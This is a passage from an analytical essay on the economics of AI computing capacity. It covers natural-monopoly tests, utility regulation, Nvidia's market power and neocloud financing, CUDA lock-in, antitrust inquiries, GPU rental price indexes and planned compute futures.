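All these mechanisms could leave a market with three, five or ten large owners. Natural monopoly is a stronger claim, with an exact test that the economist William Baumol set out in 1977. If C(Q) is the cost to one firm of producing a total output Q, the industry is a natural monopoly at that output when:

C(Q) < C(q₁) + C(q₂) + … + C(qₙ)

A cost function is subadditive if one firm can supply Q hours of computing at a lower total cost than two or more firms could, however they divided Q among themselves. The average cost of an hour does not have to keep falling for this to be true.

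Consider a hypothetical market where the unit of output is 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, used for a year. Each firm spends $400 million a year on chip design, software and central staff, whatever its size. Chips, buildings and power cost $1,000 million for each unit. In millions of dollars, a firm that produces q units therefore spends:

C(q) = 400 + 1,000q

One firm supplying ten units spends $10,400 million. Two firms supplying five units each spend $10,800 million in total, because both pay the $400 million fixed cost. A single firm can supply any quantity at the lowest total cost, so this market is a natural monopoly.

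Now suppose that each firm uses its best sites and cheapest power first and pays more for every further megawatt. Adding 20q² to each firm's costs captures this:

C(q) = 400 + 1,000q + 20q²

| Market | Cost with one firm ($ million) | Cost with two equal firms ($ million) | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant site and power costs, 10 units | 10,400 | 10,800 | One firm |
| Rising site and power costs, 6 units | 7,120 | 7,160 | One firm |
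| Rising site and power costs, 10 units | 12,400 | 11,800 | Two firms |

Splitting the output between two firms halves the extra site and power cost but adds another $400 million of fixed cost. At six units, splitting saves $360 million in site and power costs, so one firm is still cheaper. At ten units it saves $1,000 million, so the market is no longer a natural monopoly. The two options cost the same at about 6.3 units.

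By the same formula, the cheapest number of firms is about Q√(20 ÷ F), where F is the fixed cost in millions of dollars. If fixed costs quadruple, that number halves, and if demand then doubles, the number recovers. Korinek and Vipra make a similar argument about AI models. Rising investment requirements reduce the number of firms that a market of a given size can support, which they call "a growing force towards natural monopoly", but the market is growing too. They consider it unclear whether investment requirements or the market will grow faster.

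The example assumes that a firm's cost depends only on its own size, an assumption that matters a great deal in real power shortages. It is nearly true in Ohio, where, Marciniak reports, special tariffs aim to put infrastructure risk more directly on large data-centre users. It also fits a training cluster that has outgrown its local grid connection. But if two firms draw on the same crowded grid, their combined demand raises the price for both. Splitting output between them saves nothing on power and still duplicates the $400 million, so one firm remains cheapest. A firm that fills one site can also build elsewhere, just as a rival would. Scarce power therefore breaks up a natural monopoly only if it raises a firm's unit costs as that firm grows, rather than making compute more expensive for everyone.

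The test can also make a small saving look important. With constant costs, one firm saves less than 4 percent compared with two. If that firm then raised its price by 5 percent, customers would be worse off than with two firms. Narechania and Sitaraman give no cost curve for the cloud that would show how large the real saving is. They also describe the cloud market as an oligopoly, a market with a few large sellers, so their case does not depend on one firm being cheapest.

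Narechania argued in an earlier article that AI models are expensive to train but cheap to run, so the average cost of an answer falls as use grows. Goldstein and Salib reply with rough figures: training GPT-5 may have cost $1 billion and running it for its users $5 billion a year, against more than $13 billion of revenue. They conclude that fixed costs are too small to exclude rivals. On these figures, though, the market still meets Baumol's test for a single firm, which would spend $6 billion, while two firms that each trained a model and shared the users would spend $7 billion. Small fixed costs do make this duplication cheap, which matters for policy.

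Another part of their argument applies better to data centres. Goldstein and Salib imagine a ping-pong ball factory that is running at full capacity. A second company may be able to build the next factory as cheaply as the first company could, or more cheaply. Data centres also come in separate buildings and campuses. If a second campus costs the same whoever builds it, a large owner's only remaining natural advantage is spreading its central costs across its campuses. Goldstein and Salib take no position on whether cloud and chip companies will keep their market power.

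### Regulating compute as a utility

Some who expect concentration conclude that governments should regulate computing capacity as they once regulated railways and telephone companies. Narechania and Sitaraman would require cloud providers to serve any customer at transparent, uniform and public prices. Vipra and Myers West propose similar duties for companies at key points in the supply chain. The Open Markets Institute's *Envisioning and Governing AI in the Public Interest* argues from the history of railroads, telecommunications and utilities for rules against discrimination, which would stop a cloud provider from shutting out AI developers that compete with its own AI division. Korinek and Vipra consider a version for AI models, based on American utility law, under which similar customers would pay the same price for similar services.

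The main difficulty with equal-terms rules is deciding which customers are similar. A lab that commits to 50,000 chips for five years lets the owner borrow against its contract, so a lower price for that lab may reflect a real saving. Banning the discount makes new data centres harder to finance, but allowing it lets owners favour whom they like. Narechania and Sitaraman concede that these rules are hard to police, because regulators must monitor prices and treatment, or wait for complaints from businesses that depend on the company they would report. Equal terms also don't add any chips, so in a shortage someone still has to decide which customers wait.

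Regulators could go further and set the price themselves, usually at a level that earns the owner a reasonable return. For compute, they would first have to decide how long a chip lasts. Writing off the $40,000 chip over five years adds $1.14 to its hourly cost, while writing it off over three adds $1.90. A company whose chips become obsolete sooner than the regulator assumes would lose money on each one and might stop buying them. Goldstein and Salib object more broadly to utility regulation of AI models. They argue that experts disagree so much about where AI is heading that only many competing bets will find the best path, and that a regulator who sets prices and quality would suppress those bets. This objection is weaker for a data centre's buildings and power supply, which change much more slowly than models.

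A separation rule would stop cloud providers from selling certain other products. Narechania and Sitaraman's precedent is the Hepburn Act of 1906, which barred American railways from carrying goods made by companies in which they held a stake. A similar rule for AI would separate cloud computing from AI models and applications, so that a cloud provider had no model of its own to favour. They consider this easier to enforce than equal treatment, because it only requires checking whether a company runs a forbidden business. They would still add equal-access rules, because a separated cloud provider could charge everyone too much or choose which customers to serve.

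Korinek and Vipra note that separation would give up the benefits of one firm owning both the data centres and the model. Such a firm can avoid charging two profit margins, coordinate better, and invest in specialised equipment without fearing that an outside buyer will later force the price down. Supporters of separation also disagree about which businesses to separate. Vipra and Myers West would separate cloud provision from chip design, because a cloud provider's own chips can tie customers to its services. Narechania and Sitaraman allow that regulators might keep the two together. Separating them would remove Google and Amazon as competitors to Nvidia, unless they sold their chip businesses to a buyer able to continue them.

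Public computing capacity would give some customers an alternative to private providers without interfering with those providers. Narechania and Sitaraman cite a Japanese government plan for a supercomputer whose cloud services AI companies can use, and they suggest a research cloud that universities, nonprofits and government would jointly own. They warn against public programmes that merely buy computing time from the largest cloud providers. *Monopolization in Generative AI Market*, a law journal article, proposes a nationalised compute supply if other remedies fail.

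An obvious objection to public computing capacity is its scale. Vipra and Myers West report that in 2023 Britain planned to spend £900 million on a supercomputer, while Amazon announced $35 billion for data centres in Virginia alone. In the hypothetical market, 100 megawatts cost $1,000 million a year, so the British budget would cover roughly one year of that capacity. Public capacity also depends on political support. Britain's next government shelved the plan in 2024 and approved a £750 million machine in Edinburgh a year later. Vipra and Myers West doubt that public access alone would change the market. Goldstein and Salib are sceptical about state-backed AI developers because private investors already invest heavily in AI and everyone competes for the same scarce engineers. Public capacity can still help academics whom private sellers do not serve, which takes far less capacity than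 lowering market prices.

These remedies also rest on conflicting views of the market. Regulated prices make most sense if a single supplier is cheapest and competition would waste money, whereas a public rival makes most sense if another supplier can lower prices at an acceptable cost. Goldstein and Salib think the proposals cannot all be right. They would leave the AI model industry alone for now, even if it proved to be a natural monopoly, because they think the gains from innovation outweigh the cost of duplicated spending.

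## The case that market power lies with the chip makers

Most of those remedies would fall on the firms that own data centres, but the widest margin in the supply chain is one step earlier, in chips. Nvidia's revenue in the three months to 25 October 2026 was $115.8 billion, of which $107.6 billion came from data centres. According to its results for that quarter, its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making the products, was 74.8 percent. It had been 73.4 percent a year earlier. Research, salaries and other operating expenses came to only $9.2 billion, so Nvidia kept about 67 cents of each dollar of sales as operating profit. Amazon's cloud business, which already earns more than a commodity seller should, kept 37 cents in 2024.

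Suppose that $30,000 of the outlay on the $40,000 chip from the earlier examples goes to Nvidia. At a 75 percent gross margin, Nvidia's gross profit is $22,500, which spread over 35,000 hours makes up 64 cents of the $1.74 hourly break-even rent. If rival chip makers forced Nvidia to halve its price, the break-even rent would drop to $1.31.

The shortage of chips may explain part of this profit. Nvidia's gross margin has stayed above 70 percent since mid-2023, apart from one quarter in 2025 when American export rules forced a large write-off. Demand has exceeded supply for nearly all of that time, so nobody has yet seen what Nvidia can charge in a glut.

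### How concentrated each stage is

Akimitsu gives figures for each step of chip production, most of them for 2025 and compiled in July 2026. The cloud index was 1,410 on the same scale.

| Stage | Leading share | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design software | 74% (three firms) | 2,030 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 57% (SK Hynix) | 4,174 |
| AI accelerators | 86% (Nvidia) | 7,400 to 7,600, calculated from the share |
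| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 |
| Leading-edge fabrication | 92% (Taiwan) | None for firms |
| Most advanced lithography machines | 100% (ASML) | 10,000 |

Akimitsu does not publish an index for accelerators, but Nvidia's 86 percent share puts it between 7,396 and 7,592 points. The upper figure assumes that a single firm holds the other 14 percent. The fabrication figure covers a country rather than a single firm. It may also be somewhat high now, because it rests partly on research from 2021, before TSMC began volume production in Arizona.

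The accelerator share also depends on what is measured. Analysts' estimates often use revenue, which overstates Nvidia's share of the world's computation. Google pays close to the cost of making its TPUs, while Nvidia's customers also pay Nvidia's margin, so a dollar spent on TPUs buys more computation than a dollar spent on Nvidia chips.

The larger a concentrated stage's share of the cost of computing, the more it can raise the price. In Akimitsu's framework, a 10 percent rise in the price of an input that makes up half the cost of a product raises that cost by 5 percent. Nvidia's price is about half the cost of an hour in the example above, so Nvidia can hurt customers through price. A supplier whose part makes up 1 percent of the cost could double its price and add only 1 percent to the total, so the threat it poses is that it can stop production altogether.

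Memory makers now seem able to take some of Nvidia's margin. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) reports that Nvidia expects its gross margin to fall to 71 or 72 percent in the quarter to January 2027, because it is absorbing higher component costs on orders it accepted at older prices. Nvidia plans to raise prices in the next fiscal year and expects the margin to recover to 72 or 73 percent. A firm with many close competitors could not count on passing on such costs. But Nvidia does not expect its margin to return to 75 percent, which suggests that its suppliers will keep part of the gain from higher component prices.

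Nvidia has responded by ordering years ahead. Fortune (2026) put its supply commitments at $50.3 billion in October 2025 and $95.2 billion three months later. They reached $279 billion by July 2026 and $390 billion by October, with memory accounting for most of the latest increase. Nvidia would still owe much of this money if demand collapsed. Orders this large may encourage suppliers to build factories that everyone will eventually use, but they may also leave AMD or Google short of memory until those factories open. The totals do not show which effect is larger.

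### Why a chip maker prefers many small buyers

The economist Joseph Spengler showed in 1950 that two successive monopolies in a supply chain charge customers more, and earn less between them, than a single firm would. This gives a chip maker a reason to want competition among the firms that rent out its chips.

Suppose that at a rent of P dollars an hour, customers use 5 − P billion chip-hours a year. Each hour costs the chip maker 20 cents to supply and the data-centre owner 80 cents, not counting the chip maker's charge. If many owners compete, rent settles at that charge plus 80 cents. The chip maker earns the most by charging $2.20 an hour. Rent is then $3.00, customers use 2 billion hours, and the chip maker earns $4 billion. If one firm owns all the data centres, it adds its own markup. The chip maker's best charge is still $2.20, but rent rises to $4.00, use falls to 1 billion hours,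 and the chip maker earns only $2 billion. Nvidia and the people who rent its chips therefore share an interest in having many competing cloud providers.

Large buyers can also threaten to design their own chips. With the $1 billion design cost and $5,000 saving per chip assumed earlier, a hyperscaler that needs 500,000 chips would save $3,000 per chip after paying for the design, so Nvidia would have to cut its price by about that much to keep the order. If 25 neoclouds each bought 20,000 chips instead, none would save enough to recover the design cost, so they could not make the same threat. Hyperscalers do pay less than the average customer, and Epoch AI adjusts its estimates of their chip purchases to account for this.

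In November 2026, Daniel Newman, who runs the research firm Futurum Group, made the same point, calling neoclouds Nvidia's "biggest sustained bet" on large customers that won't develop their own chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Signals AI Financing Flywheel Will Continue, But ‘Disciplined’*. The bet seems to be working. In the October quarter, sales to hyperscalers rose 71 percent from a year earlier to $60.1 billion, while sales to neoclouds, companies and other data-centre customers rose 195 percent to $47.5 billion. The second group's share of data-centre revenue rose from about 31 to 44 percent in a year.

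### Allocations, guarantees and stakes

During the 2023 shortage Nvidia favoured smaller clouds when it allocated chips. Since then it has also supported neoclouds financially through "AI cloud agreements", which it describes in its quarterly report to the US securities regulator for the period to 26 July 2026 (reproduced by OpenCapital). A neocloud buys Nvidia's hardware and Nvidia commits to rent capacity on it, which in effect guarantees the neocloud a minimum income. The neocloud can withdraw that capacity whenever another customer offers more, and Nvidia's commitment shrinks as others use the machines. If the deal meets certain conditions, Nvidia also takes a share of the rent those customers pay.

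These commitments totalled $36 billion in July and $32 billion in October. CoreWeave's arrangement began with a $6.3 billion order and runs to April 2032, according to Observer's *Nvidia’s Colette Kress Signals the End of No-Strings A.I. Financing* (2026).

Nvidia can offer such insurance more cheaply than a bank because it can set its profit on the chip against any loss. Suppose it guarantees $2.00 an hour and the market rent falls to $1.50 for the chip's whole five years. Nvidia loses 50 cents on each of 35,000 hours, or $17,500, which is less than the $22,500 it made on selling the chip. This advantage exists only if Nvidia would not have sold the chip without the guarantee, and in a shortage somebody else would have bought it. A guarantee given in a shortage therefore has little effect on how many chips Nvidia sells and mainly affects who owns them. That is what one would expect if Nvidia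 wants to keep many customers, though it may simply be preparing for the end of the shortage.

A much larger guarantee covers a campus in Pike County, Ohio, where OpenAI will lease about 4.25 gigawatts of computing capacity for 20 years. In August 2026 Nvidia agreed to cover up to $105 billion of OpenAI's lease and power payments if OpenAI defaults. In exchange, the site will host only Nvidia's AI hardware, with limited exceptions. Nvidia estimates that each generation of chips installed there could bring it $150 billion to $200 billion, according to Jon Peddie Research. OpenAI is designing its own accelerators with Broadcom, and most of this campus would be closed to them. Of all Nvidia's arrangements, this one comes closest to market foreclosure, because it reserves a scarce site with power for one chip maker. OpenAI could have leased elsewhere, but few landlords would accept a tenant without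 a strong credit rating. The guarantee ends once OpenAI has such a rating.

Nvidia also buys shares in its customers. Tunguz (2026), a venture investor's analysis, puts Nvidia's equity in AI startups and neoclouds at $101 billion. The filing shows that Nvidia added a net $31.0 billion to its stakes in private companies in the six months to July, up from $0.9 billion in the same months of 2025. It had committed another $25 billion to future investments.

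The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* describes the company as "something of a central bank" for buyers beyond the technology giants. In the July filing, Nvidia's commitments to neoclouds are $36 billion in cloud agreements and $3.5 billion in guarantees of their data-centre leases. The total in the headline seems to include the $105 billion for OpenAI, which is a customer of clouds rather than a neocloud.

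Colette Kress, who became interim chief executive when Jensen Huang resigned in November 2026, has since stressed the limits of this support. Neocloud commitments take effect only if the operator finds its own financing, finishes the site on time and delivers working capacity that Nvidia accepts. Kress presented this as a clarification of existing terms, but Reuters and the Wall Street Journal described it as a pause on new revenue-sharing deals, according to Observer. If demand for computing fell, Nvidia would have to pay out on its guarantees while selling fewer chips.

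### How CUDA slows substitution

A cheaper rival chip is of little use if a customer's programs run badly on it. Nvidia released its CUDA software in 2007 to let programmers use its graphics chips for general calculation. CUDA includes a programming language, a compiler that turns programs into instructions for the chip, and libraries of ready-made routines for common tasks such as multiplying matrices. It runs only on Nvidia's chips, and its licence forbids developers to reverse-engineer its output for use on other companies' chips.

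Most AI developers never write CUDA themselves, because PyTorch breaks a model into standard operations and calls a ready-made routine for each. AMD supplies routines for its own chips, so an ordinary model will often run on an AMD accelerator with few changes. The parts that developers have tuned by hand are harder to move, such as routines for attention, the operation that lets a language model relate words to one another. Engineers must rewrite those parts for the new chip, then find out why the result is slow or occasionally wrong.

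Suppose a rival chip rents for 25 percent less than an Nvidia chip but runs at only 70 percent of the speed because its software is poorly tuned. Each calculation then costs 7 percent more than on the Nvidia chip (0.75 ÷ 0.70 = 1.07). If engineers raise the speed to 90 percent, each calculation costs 17 percent less. If that tuning costs $10 million, a customer that spends $20 million a year on computing would need three years to recover the money, by which time both chips would be out of date. A lab that spends $2 billion a year would recover it in 11 days.

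Small customers are therefore much more locked in to CUDA than large ones. This also affects neoclouds, which mostly rent to many smaller customers and must stock the chips those customers already know how to use. According to Assodigitale's *Nvidia verso la chiusura dell’indagine antitrust francese su GPU e software CUDA*, the French competition authority warned in June 2024 that the industry depended on CUDA, and noted that CUDA was the only software fully compatible with certain key GPUs.

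### Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei

The best evidence against Nvidia's market power comes from Google, which holds about 25 percent of all AI compute sold since 2022. Around three quarters of that runs on TPUs, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*. The TPUs Google holds would therefore make up nearly a fifth of the world's stock on their own. Google paid roughly $12 billion to $13 billion for the chips in 2025, when Nvidia's data-centre revenue was about $200 billion a year.

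For years Google kept its TPUs in its own data centres, where outsiders could only rent them. In October 2025 Anthropic announced that it would use up to a million of them through Google's cloud. By April 2026 Broadcom, which helps Google design the chips, was planning to sell TPUs directly to outside customers such as Anthropic. Buyers could then install TPUs wherever they liked, and Google would become a more direct rival to Nvidia. At the time some analysts thought Google could not get enough TPUs for its own needs and was buying Nvidia chips to fill the gap.

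Demand for Amazon's Trainium chips also depends heavily on Anthropic. Amazon said in October 2025 that it had nearly 500,000 running in one project for the lab and expected Anthropic to be using a million by the end of the year. AMD, which sells to anyone, agreed that month to supply OpenAI with 6 gigawatts of accelerators over several years. To win the order, it gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, for a cent each as the deal progressed. AMD's chips may be very good, but that is a high price for drawing a customer away from Nvidia.

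All these volumes are large enough to matter to Nvidia's biggest buyers. But Nvidia's margin has not yet fallen, and was higher in October 2026 than a year before. On the November earnings call, an analyst asked whether Nvidia would accept lower margins to defend its share against custom chips, and Kress largely avoided the question. As long as every maker can sell all it produces, none has much reason to start a price war.

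Chinese chips compete mainly in China. Epoch AI attributes all of Huawei's Ascend accelerators to Chinese customers because it has found no evidence of significant sales abroad. Customers headquartered in China provided 15 percent of Nvidia's revenue in the six months to July 2025 and 7 percent in the same months of 2026. American export controls and Beijing's preference for domestic suppliers explain much of that fall, so the fall is weak evidence of how Huawei would do against Nvidia if buyers could choose freely.

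Google, Amazon and AMD also rely on TSMC to manufacture their chips, and on the same three companies for high-bandwidth memory. If they took half the accelerator market, the index for accelerators would fall sharply, but the indexes for packaging and memory would barely change.

### Where the competition inquiries stand

The US Department of Justice began examining Nvidia under President Biden and has continued under President Trump. A Reuters report from October 2026, published by NDTV as *US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, describes questions about Nvidia's acquisitions, investments and sales practices. Officials have explored whether Nvidia offered more AI chips to customers who also bought its networking equipment and processors based on technology from Groq, a startup that designs chips for inference. Such offers would give Nvidia considerable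 power over customers during a shortage, because they would agree to a lot to get GPUs sooner.

In 2025 Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired its founder and engineers without buying the company. The Justice Department is examining whether Nvidia chose that structure to avoid a merger review, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*. It is also examining whether Nvidia's planned $12.93 billion purchase of Hugging Face, the main site where developers share AI models, would give it control of a vital distribution point. Nvidia has said the site will keep supporting other companies' chips.

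On 12 November Semafor reported an antitrust investigation of Nvidia but did not give its scope, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Faces DOJ Antitrust Probe As Fallout From Jensen Huang's Exit Widens*. It may well be the same investigation. These investigations often take years, and this one may end without a lawsuit. Nvidia's financing of neoclouds adds to its legal risk, according to LeMagIT's *La menace d’un procès antitrust pèserait sur Nvidia* (2026).

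In France, investigators searched Nvidia's offices in September 2023. The competition authority's chief investigator said on 9 July 2026 that the inquiry was nearly over, according to Reuters' *L'enquête de l'Autorité française de la concurrence sur Nvidia*. His staff still had to choose between closing the case and sending Nvidia a formal statement of objections, which the company could answer before any ruling. A fine could reach 10 percent of Nvidia's worldwide revenue. In December 2024, the European Commission unconditionally approved Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, which makes software for managing GPUs.

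China's market regulator opened an investigation that same month into whether Nvidia had broken promises it made in 2020 to get approval to buy Mellanox, a maker of networking equipment. One promise was not to force customers to buy the two companies' products together. In September 2025 the regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had violated the anti-monopoly law and said it would investigate further. The announcement came during trade talks with Washington, so it is hard to tell how much competition concerns influenced it.

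American courts can punish foreign firms for a conspiracy that harms American buyers. In 2005 Samsung and Hynix pleaded guilty in the United States to fixing memory prices and paid fines of $300 million and $185 million. Akimitsu therefore goes too far in arguing that antitrust cannot reach the most concentrated stages of the supply chain because they are abroad or controlled by states. But courts have much less basis for acting against a firm such as TSMC when it dominates because no other firm can do the job as well.

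### Uniform capacity from a single source

Competition among chip makers might lower rents, but it would also make compute less of a commodity, since hours from different clouds are alike mainly because the clouds rent out the same Nvidia chips. If Google's and Amazon's chips took half the market, a futures contract on H100 hours would cover a smaller share of it, and customers who had tuned their programs for TPUs would have fewer clouds to choose from.

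The cloud market's concentration index of 1,410 treats each neocloud as an independent competitor, but Nvidia supplies their chips, owns shares in several and guarantees part of the income of some. It therefore has some control over how many neoclouds there are. Kress's stricter terms will show which of them can borrow without Nvidia's help. Google and Amazon have the best chance of ending Nvidia's dominance, but they are also two of the largest owners of data centres. They would be the first to gain any margin that Nvidia lost to them, and would pass it on to customers only if they had to compete for their business.

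## Whether one hour of computing can replace another

A good is fungible if one unit can replace another with no loss to the buyer. Hours of H100 time can differ in ways customers care about, including the number of chips, the speed of the network between them, how often they fail, where they are, the length of the contract and who could access the data. Those who expect compute to become a commodity treat these hours as interchangeable, like wheat of the same grade.

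### What the name of a chip leaves out

Even chips of the same model differ in speed, because they leave the factory with small variations and each slows down or speeds up to stay within its power and heat limits. *PRISM* (2025) timed the same matrix multiplication on more than 20,000 Nvidia GPUs in working clusters and found variation of 1.6 to 14 percent. *GEM* (2026) tested 128 of Nvidia's cheaper L40 chips, and the fastest ran a language model 27.7 percent faster than the slowest. Someone who rents a single chip may never notice, but a training job runs only as fast as its slowest chip. If one chip in a thousand takes 14 percent longer on each step, the thousand do the work of about 877 until the operator finds and replaces it.

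The number of chips in one place matters far more. The owner of a large cluster can split it up for small customers, but small lots in separate buildings cannot replace the one connected block that a large training run needs. If large blocks became cheaper per hour than small lots, owners would break them up until the prices met. But if large blocks become more expensive, the price comes back down only when more are built, which takes a year or more. Elon Musk said in December 2026 that rents were rising for large, well-networked blocks and falling for small ones. He has an interest in saying so, because his company SpaceX owns xAI, which rents out capacity, but his claim is consistent with substitution working in only one direction.

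Reliability also matters more as a job grows, because one failed chip can stop all the others. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 H100s, or one every three hours. At that rate, a lab loses about 5 percent of its time if each restart takes ten minutes, and about a third if it takes an hour. Two clouds with identical chips can therefore provide very different amounts of useful computing per hour, depending on how quickly their staff and software deal with faults.

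Location matters little for training, but it matters a lot for a chatbot that must answer quickly or a company whose data must stay in the country. Security requirements can also rule out a seller. American federal agencies generally need cloud services that have passed a government security review, and a hospital is unlikely to send patient records to a stranger's machine rented through an online marketplace, even at a low price.

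The terms of the contract can change the price more than any of this. In June 2026, the prices that Amazon, Google and Microsoft listed for H100s averaged $10.08 an hour on demand and $2.87 for interruptible capacity, which the provider can take back at short notice (*Spotlight*, 2026). Much the same hardware therefore cost 3.5 times as much when the customer could count on keeping it. *Spotlight* describes a way to run part of a model's training on interruptible chips. The two kinds of hour are closer substitutes for a lab that can do this, so fungibility depends partly on the buyer's engineering.

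Hours differ for sellers too, because customers use them differently. One program may keep a chip's memory busy while another mostly uses its arithmetic units. *Agora* (2025) found that jobs billed at the same hourly rate on the same hardware differed by up to 45 times in their use of individual resources. It proposes charging for the resources instead, but calculates that a provider with a fixed set of customers would usually lose revenue by switching. That may be one reason providers still sell computing by the hour.

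### One chip at many prices

If H100 hours were interchangeable, they would sell for about the same price everywhere at a given moment. The prices below are from June to October 2026.

| What the customer rents | Date | Price per H100-hour | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscaler, interruptible | June | $1.78 to $4.98 | *Spotlight* |
| Hyperscaler, on demand, eight-chip server | June | $6.88 to $12.29 | *Spotlight* |
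| Specialist cloud, on demand, advertised | September | About $2 to $3.50 | *AquiLLM* |
| Neocloud, index of completed rentals | 16 October | $2.74 | EconoTimes |
| On demand, median of advertised rates | 12–18 October | $3.53 | EconoTimes |

*AquiLLM* (2026), which priced H100s for research groups, found that hyperscalers' on-demand rates were roughly three times those of specialist clouds. Better networking explains only part of the gap, since Amazon listed eight connected H100s at $6.88 an hour each, slightly less than the $6.98 Microsoft charged for a single one. Some customers pay extra for the databases and security tools around the chip, or because moving would be expensive, and large customers negotiate discounts that don't appear in list prices. A wide spread of list prices is therefore good evidence that customers don't choose providers on chip-hours alone, but it doesn't reliably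 show how much the hours themselves differ.

The two October figures are more alike, but the advertised median was still 29 percent above the index of completed rentals. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) warns against comparing them directly, because they use different data over different periods. The median came from 36 listings by 34 providers, while the index gives more weight to larger rentals. Weighting alone can produce a large gap. If one seller rents out 900 hours at $2.60 and another rents out 100 hours at $4.00, the average price is $2.74 when weighted by volume and $3.30 when each seller counts once. Both are correct, but a lender who wants to know what an H100 earns and a startup that wants to know what it will have to pay need different ones.

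Anyone who publishes a rental index has to make such choices, and the main publishers have made them differently.

| Publisher | What the index measures | Futures or bets that use it |
|---|---|---|
| Silicon Data | On-demand hourly rents; the CME versions cover neoclouds only | CME Group (under review) |
| Ornn | Spot prices from live trades | ICE (planned), Kalshi (trading) |
| Compute Desk | Private deals for bulk reserved capacity | Nodal Exchange (planned), a Cyprus venue (trading) |
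| SemiAnalysis | Weighted mean across hyperscalers, neoclouds and marketplaces, with contract surveys | None announced |

SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, also separates prices by contract length, from on-demand to five years. *The Great GPU Shortage* introduces the firm's index of one-year H100 contract prices, built from surveys of buyers and sellers. The firm's *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes a formula designed to keep the composite index from jumping just because a source of prices joins or leaves.

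Different ways of measuring rental prices can produce different trends as well as different levels. Semafor reported that Ornn's data showed the H100's rent rising 63 percent in a month in spring 2026. *SDH100RT SDB200RT Silicon Index*, an anonymous online guide, describes a Bloomberg chart from late May on which Silicon Data's H100 index rose only modestly while Ornn's diverged sharply. The guide favours Silicon Data and is weak evidence by itself, but the gap is plausible because spot prices react to a shortage at once, whereas a cloud provider may keep its on-demand rate unchanged for weeks and run out of machines.

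### The planned contracts and a hedge in numbers

CME Group's planned H100 and B200 futures are settled in cash, so no one delivers any computing. When a contract ends, the losing side pays the winning side the difference between the agreed price and the index. CME Group's *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026) lists a contract for each of the next 36 months and sets the size at 730 GPU-hours, or one chip running for an average month. A one-cent change in the hourly price therefore changes a contract's value by $7.30. According to CME Group's *The new currency for the AI economy*, both contracts track the hourly on-demand rents of neoclouds and exclude those of hyperscalers.

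The rival exchange group ICE plans cash-settled futures on Ornn's index. It has also announced contracts on COIL, an index that adjusts compute prices for energy. The COIL contracts would trade alongside ICE's gas and power futures. In September Nodal Exchange, which specialises in electricity futures, announced contracts on Compute Desk's index, according to *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute*.

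Suppose a lab will need 1,000 H100s for one month next year. It buys 1,000 CME contracts for that month at $2.75 an hour, covering 730,000 hours. By the end of the month the index has risen to $3.50, and the lab's cloud provider charges $3.50 too. The lab pays $2,555,000 in rent and gains 75 cents on each of the 730,000 hours, or $547,500, from the futures. Its net cost is $2,007,500, the $2.75 an hour it set out to pay.

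The hedge works because the lab's own price matched the index. In general the lab ends up paying:

net price = F + (P − S)

F is the futures price the lab agreed to, P is what it pays its provider, and S is the index when the contract ends. Traders call P − S the basis. A steady basis is not a problem, because the lab can plan for it. If the lab needs a well-networked block that always costs 50 cents more than the index, it locks in $3.25 instead of $2.75.

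If the market moves as Musk described, the block rises from $3.25 to $4.25 while the index, which follows small on-demand rentals, falls from $2.75 to $2.45. The lab pays $3,102,500 in rent and loses $219,000 on its futures. Its net price is $2.75 + ($4.25 − $2.45) = $4.55 an hour, compared with $4.25 if it had not hedged.

Two different kinds of capacity can therefore share a futures contract, as long as their prices move together. If ρ is the correlation between changes in the buyer's price and changes in the index, a hedge of the best size removes a share ρ² of the variance in the buyer's cost. At a correlation of 0.9 it removes 81 percent, and at 0.5 only 25 percent. A lab would want to know the correlation before trading, but the deal prices needed to estimate it are mostly private.

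An index of bulk reserved deals, such as Compute Desk's, should follow the price the lab pays more closely. But outsiders cannot check it as easily, because the contracts are private. On-demand rents are easier to observe, but the largest buyers seldom pay them.

### The regulator's doubts

American exchanges may list a new futures contract by certifying to the CFTC that the contract complies with the law, or they may ask the agency to approve it. Either way, the contract must not be "readily susceptible to manipulation". Under CFTC guidance, the settlement price of a cash-settled contract should be reliable, public and timely, and should come from a market with plenty of trading. The CFTC expects most compute contracts to be cash-settled at first, since computing would be difficult to deliver physically.

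The CFTC's request for comment, published in August 2026, gives a preliminary view that compute may not yet have the fungibility, standardisation and liquidity (enough trading that one deal barely moves the price) of the goods that usually underlie futures. The CFTC says that prices depend on factors such as provider, region and contract structure, and that a market would probably need standard terms for all of them. People have not agreed on the unit, which could be an hour on a B200 or a number of tokens from a language model. Private deals also leave little current or historical price data.

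None of this has to be permanent. A footnote in the request quotes a 1982 Supreme Court decision on how American grain exchanges developed. Traders on the exchanges standardized quantity, quality, time and place until only price was left to negotiate, which helped make wheat fungible. An exchange could try to do the same for clusters by specifying a size, a network speed and a repair time, but the more it specifies, the fewer deals will fit the contract.

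The concern about dominant sellers is harder to fix with better definitions. The CFTC thinks large participants may have enough pricing power to manipulate a benchmark or favour some customers. It notes that some published price series rely on rates posted by the providers themselves, and asks what would stop a provider from changing a posted rate, moving capacity onto or off a venue that feeds the index, or declining to trade while the index is being calculated.

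A seller holding contracts tied to an index of advertised prices could profit by raising its own listing. Suppose the index were the simple average of 36 advertised prices, the number of listings in the October sample. If the seller raised its listing by $1, the index would rise by 2.8 cents, worth about $20 on each 730-hour contract. With 10,000 contracts, the seller would gain about $200,000 and might never have to rent out a chip at the higher price. A median would barely move, and to raise an index of completed rentals, the seller would have to find a customer. But an index weighted by volume gives the largest sellers the most influence, which was the CFTC's initial concern.

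Private price reporting has been abused before. In the early 2000s, traders at several American energy companies reported false deals to the publications that compiled natural gas price indexes. One of those companies, El Paso, paid $20 million in 2003 to settle the CFTC's case against it.

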